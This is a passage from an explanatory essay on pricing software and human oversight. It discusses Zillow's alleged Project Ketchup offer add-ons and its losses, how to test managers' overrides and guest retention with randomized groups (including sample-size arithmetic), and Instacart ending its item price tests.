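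Most of the account of what happened inside Zillow comes from the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), in which shareholders accused the company of misleading them. The complaint relies heavily on press reports and five unnamed former employees. Zillow denied fraud, and no court has decided whether the account is true.

According to the complaint, pricing analysts checked and adjusted the software's initial estimate. Other models predicted how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. If the homeowner was interested, Zillow inspected the home and subtracted the cost of repairs from its offer.

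In early 2021, home prices rose so fast that Zillow's offers were too low. It earned 5.49% on each home before interest, above its target range of -2% to 2%, and fell behind its target for purchases. The shareholders allege that managers then began a drive for volume called Project Ketchup, and that Zillow's system started adding money to the prices its analysts had worked out. One analyst recalled valuing a home at $800,000 and seeing the system add $75,000, a figure he could not change in his spreadsheet, although he could change others.

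| Quarter of 2021 | Homes bought | What the shareholders allege | What Zillow told investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,856 | A senior manager called the missed target a "code red" | Purchases were slightly behind plan |
| Second | 3,805 | Add-ons raised offers by about 4% on average, then by more | Better pricing models had helped produce record purchases |
| Third | 9,680 | Add-ons averaged 7 to 8% and reached 90% of one analyst's offers | In October, a repair backlog; in November, unpredictable home prices |

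Raising offers was reasonable at first. Other things being equal, paying 4% more would have cut the margin from 5.49% to about 1.5%, which was within Zillow's range. Paying 7 or 8% more would have turned it into a loss of roughly 1.5 to 2.5%. One former employee said purchases caught up with the target around August, but he didn't think Zillow removed the add-ons.

Analysts complained to the machine-learning team, which reportedly insisted that the system was working as it should. Zillow asked one analyst to review homes that hadn't sold after 60 or 90 days, and each time he concluded that the home would have sold at his own price. Zillow judged him partly on the accuracy of his valuations, so the add-ons hurt his record. The analysts were still responsible for valuing homes correctly, but they could no longer change the offer.

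Repair costs would have been a misleading sign at Zillow, which was repairing houses rather than customers' goodwill, though this work also depended on prices somebody else had set. A former manager said that average spending on repairs fell from between $8,000 and $10,000 a home to about $4,500, as Zillow did less to each one. Zillow also allegedly cut contractors' rates, and they began refusing jobs. Homes waited for repairs while each cost Zillow about $225 a day to hold. An owner who watches repair costs should also watch the repair backlog.

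Zillow sold only 3,032 homes in the third quarter (Michigan Public, 2021), so its inventory grew by more than 6,600 homes. In November it announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut a quarter of its workforce. The company wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). That is about $31,000 for each home it bought that quarter.

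The company expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. It had stopped signing new contracts in October, but it still bought 8,594 more homes under contracts it had already signed. A hotel that changes its pricing late has a milder version of this problem, because it can't undo existing bookings.

### Who raised the offers

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices". The shareholders blame managers who overruled the company's model. The former employees also disagree about where the add-ons came from. One said Zillow left its algorithm alone and put the add-ons on top. Another believed they reflected the machine-learning team's forecast of home values 60 to 90 days ahead, though he couldn't give a specific basis for this belief.

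The size of the loss doesn't show whether the software or the managers caused it. Zillow took in about $358,000 for each home it sold in the first quarter, and 7% of that is $25,000. Managers who added 7% to a correct value would have cost the company as much as a forecast that was 7% too high. But if the complaint is broadly right, people decided to pay more to buy more homes, whichever team calculated the amount. The case is therefore some evidence that putting people in charge doesn't help if they have the same target as the software and nobody else can refuse the price. It is poor evidence that a pricing algorithm will lose money if left alone.

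The lawsuit ended without resolving the question. Zillow argued that it had disclosed the "inherent pricing risks" from the start, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*, but a judge let the case continue in December 2022. The Ninth Circuit (2025) upheld a decision to let the shareholders sue as a group, a procedural ruling. The Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal in October 2026, according to the shareholders' law firm, Hagens Berman (2026).

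Later that month, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Stempel (2026), in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*, reports that the agreement still needs a judge's approval. Zillow Group (2026) expects its own cost to be $165 million after insurance. Even a verdict would not have settled who should set Zillow's prices, because the case was about what Zillow told its investors.

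### Random tests of overrides and add-ons

Zillow checked its offers against later sales. In February 2021, an executive said that when homeowners refused an offer and sold to somebody else, the sale price was within 1% of Zillow's offer. But homeowners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so accurate offers on the homes Zillow didn't buy were weak evidence that its offers on the homes it bought were accurate.

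Zillow could have avoided this problem by leaving the add-on off a randomly chosen tenth of its offers. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 homeowners accept without an add-on, and 200 accept with an add-on of $25,000. Zillow pays the add-on to all 200, including the 100 who would have sold anyway, so it spends $5 million in add-ons to get 100 more homes, or $50,000 for each additional home. Zillow would have learned the acceptance rates within weeks, long before it knew the resale prices.

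The hotel chain can randomly block some of its managers' overrides, as Zalando did, and compare the results with those of the overrides it allows. It should leave out of the test any override made to obey the law or to protect people in an emergency, and it should count complaints and repeat bookings as well as profit. If blocking overrides changes nothing for guests, the managers are not doing much for them. The owner should find out whether the managers lack time, information or interest before she concludes that nobody needs to do the job.

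### A year on simpler prices

Blocking overrides tests the manager's decisions but not the software's effect on guests' goodwill, which may take a year or more to appear. To test that effect, the owner can keep some guests on simpler prices for a year, such as one weekday and one weekend rate per season, and compare how many of them return with how many of the other guests do.

She needs a lot of customers. If a share p of them normally return and there are n in each group, the gap between the two observed shares has a variance of about 2p(1 − p)/n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the fall has to be about 2.8 times the gap's standard error. Twice the square of 2.8 is 15.7, usually rounded to 16, so to detect a fall of d she needs

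n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

Detecting a fall in retention from 90% to 89% takes 16 × 0.09 / 0.01², or about 14,400 customers in each group. Because the formula divides by the square of the fall, detecting a fall to 88% takes only a quarter as many.

Retention of 90% is more typical of an insurer than of a hotel. If 30% of guests return, detecting a one-point fall requires 33,600 guests in each group. A chain that takes 640 bookings a day would recruit that many in 105 days, if each booking came from a different guest, and would then wait a year to see who returned. A single hotel with 16 bookings a day would need more than 11 years to recruit them. It could recruit enough guests to detect a five-point fall in under six months, so a small hotel can realistically detect only large falls.

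The formula assumes that the owner assigns each customer to a group at random. She may not want to, because two guests looking at the same room at the same moment would then see different prices. If she assigns whole hotels instead, 20 to each group, guests at the same hotel are all priced the same way, but the test is much weaker. Suppose hotels' return rates typically differ by three percentage points for reasons unrelated to price. The gap between the two groups' averages will typically vary by 3 × √(2/20), or about 0.95 points, however many guests the hotels have, so a one-point fall would be very hard to detect. Comparing each hotel's return rate with its own rate from the year before would remove much of this variation.

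Comparing what different groups of customers pay takes less time. If matched bookings typically vary by $30, then by the same reasoning the owner needs 576 bookings from each group (16 × 30² / 5²) to detect an average gap of $5. She can repeat the comparison every quarter, and should use final prices so that it includes managers' discounts.

### Giving both duties to one person

The owner should write down which results would make her change the arrangement before she sees any, because someone who has just missed a target will find reasons to wait. Zillow had set a range for its margins in advance, but the range could protect the company only if someone had the power to stop buying when the forecasts were in doubt.

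If the software's prices are doing harm that staff can't repair cheaply, the owner can make one person answer for both duties. At the motel, this was worth $107 a night more than separate decisions. But Zillow's executives answered for both purchases and losses, and the purchases apparently influenced them more because they saw those every day and the losses only after months. So whoever holds both duties at the hotel should not earn a bonus based only on this month's revenue. The owner could hold back part of the bonus for a year, until she knows how many guests have returned.

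### Changing prices less often

The owner could instead keep the division and weaken the software's optimization by limiting how often it can change prices. Suppose half the motel's nights are ordinary and half are busy, and the software has to set one price for both. It will charge $70, halfway between the $60 and $80 it would otherwise choose.

| Pricing | Average profit | Average harm | Average value of a night |
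|---|---|---|---|
| Software changes the price every night | $2,600 | $1,000 | $1,600 |
| Software sets one price for all nights | $2,500 | $900 | $1,600 |
| Best price every night | $2,350 | $250 | $2,100 |

In this example, slowing the software down gains the owner nothing, because the $100 fall in harm just offsets the $100 fall in profit. The software still ignores harm when it chooses its one price. Slower pricing would help if harm accelerated more sharply as the price rose, or if the price changes themselves annoyed guests.

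Changing prices less often also gives people time to check them. A hotel that changes 1,500 prices once a week instead of every day has about 214 a day to review, which would take a manager about three and a half hours at a minute each. That is still too long for most managers, but they could review the most important prices properly.

### Ending the practice at Instacart

Sometimes the practice itself does the harm, and the best remedy is to stop it. Instacart, an American online grocery platform, had offered retailers a price-testing service since 2023. The tests could show different shoppers different prices for the same item at the same store.

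In an experiment described by Fortune (2025), Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups found five prices, ranging from $3.99 to $4.79, for the same dozen eggs from a Safeway store in Washington, D.C. Reuters' *Instacart Ends AI-Based Variable Pricing After Consumer Ire* (2025) reports that some shoppers in the study saw prices up to 23% higher than others did for the same groceries.

On December 22, 2025, Instacart announced that it was ending all item price tests immediately and admitted they had "missed the mark for some customers". It denied that the tests had ever used personal data, demographics or shopping behaviour, and told Fortune that it had assigned the prices at random. If so, any two large groups of customers would have paid about the same on average, and comparing groups would have revealed no problem. The hotel chain's owner should therefore also check how much prices differ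 between individual guests.

Instacart credited customer feedback for its decision to stop the tests, but it was also under government pressure. Consumer Reports mentions a proposed federal ban on some kinds of individualized pricing and a reported investigation by the Federal Trade Commission. The week before, Instacart had agreed to pay $60 million in refunds to settle a separate case with the agency. Complaints alone might not have stopped the tests, because a shopper who saw eggs at $4.79 couldn't tell from her own screen that someone else had seen $3.99.

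Instacart stopped showing people different prices for the same item at the same store and time. It gave up less than the announcement might suggest, because retailers still set their own prices and can charge different amounts at different stores, and Instacart kept its promotions and discounts. Neither of the other remedies would have ended the practice. Making one person responsible for both sales and trust might have narrowed the range of egg prices, and slower software might have changed them less often, but some shoppers would still have paid more than others for no reason.

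Random price differences are among the most reliable ways to learn how customers respond to price. A hotel chain that stops randomly varying prices between individual guests can still vary them by week or by hotel, but it will learn more slowly, and its software may set less profitable prices in the meantime.
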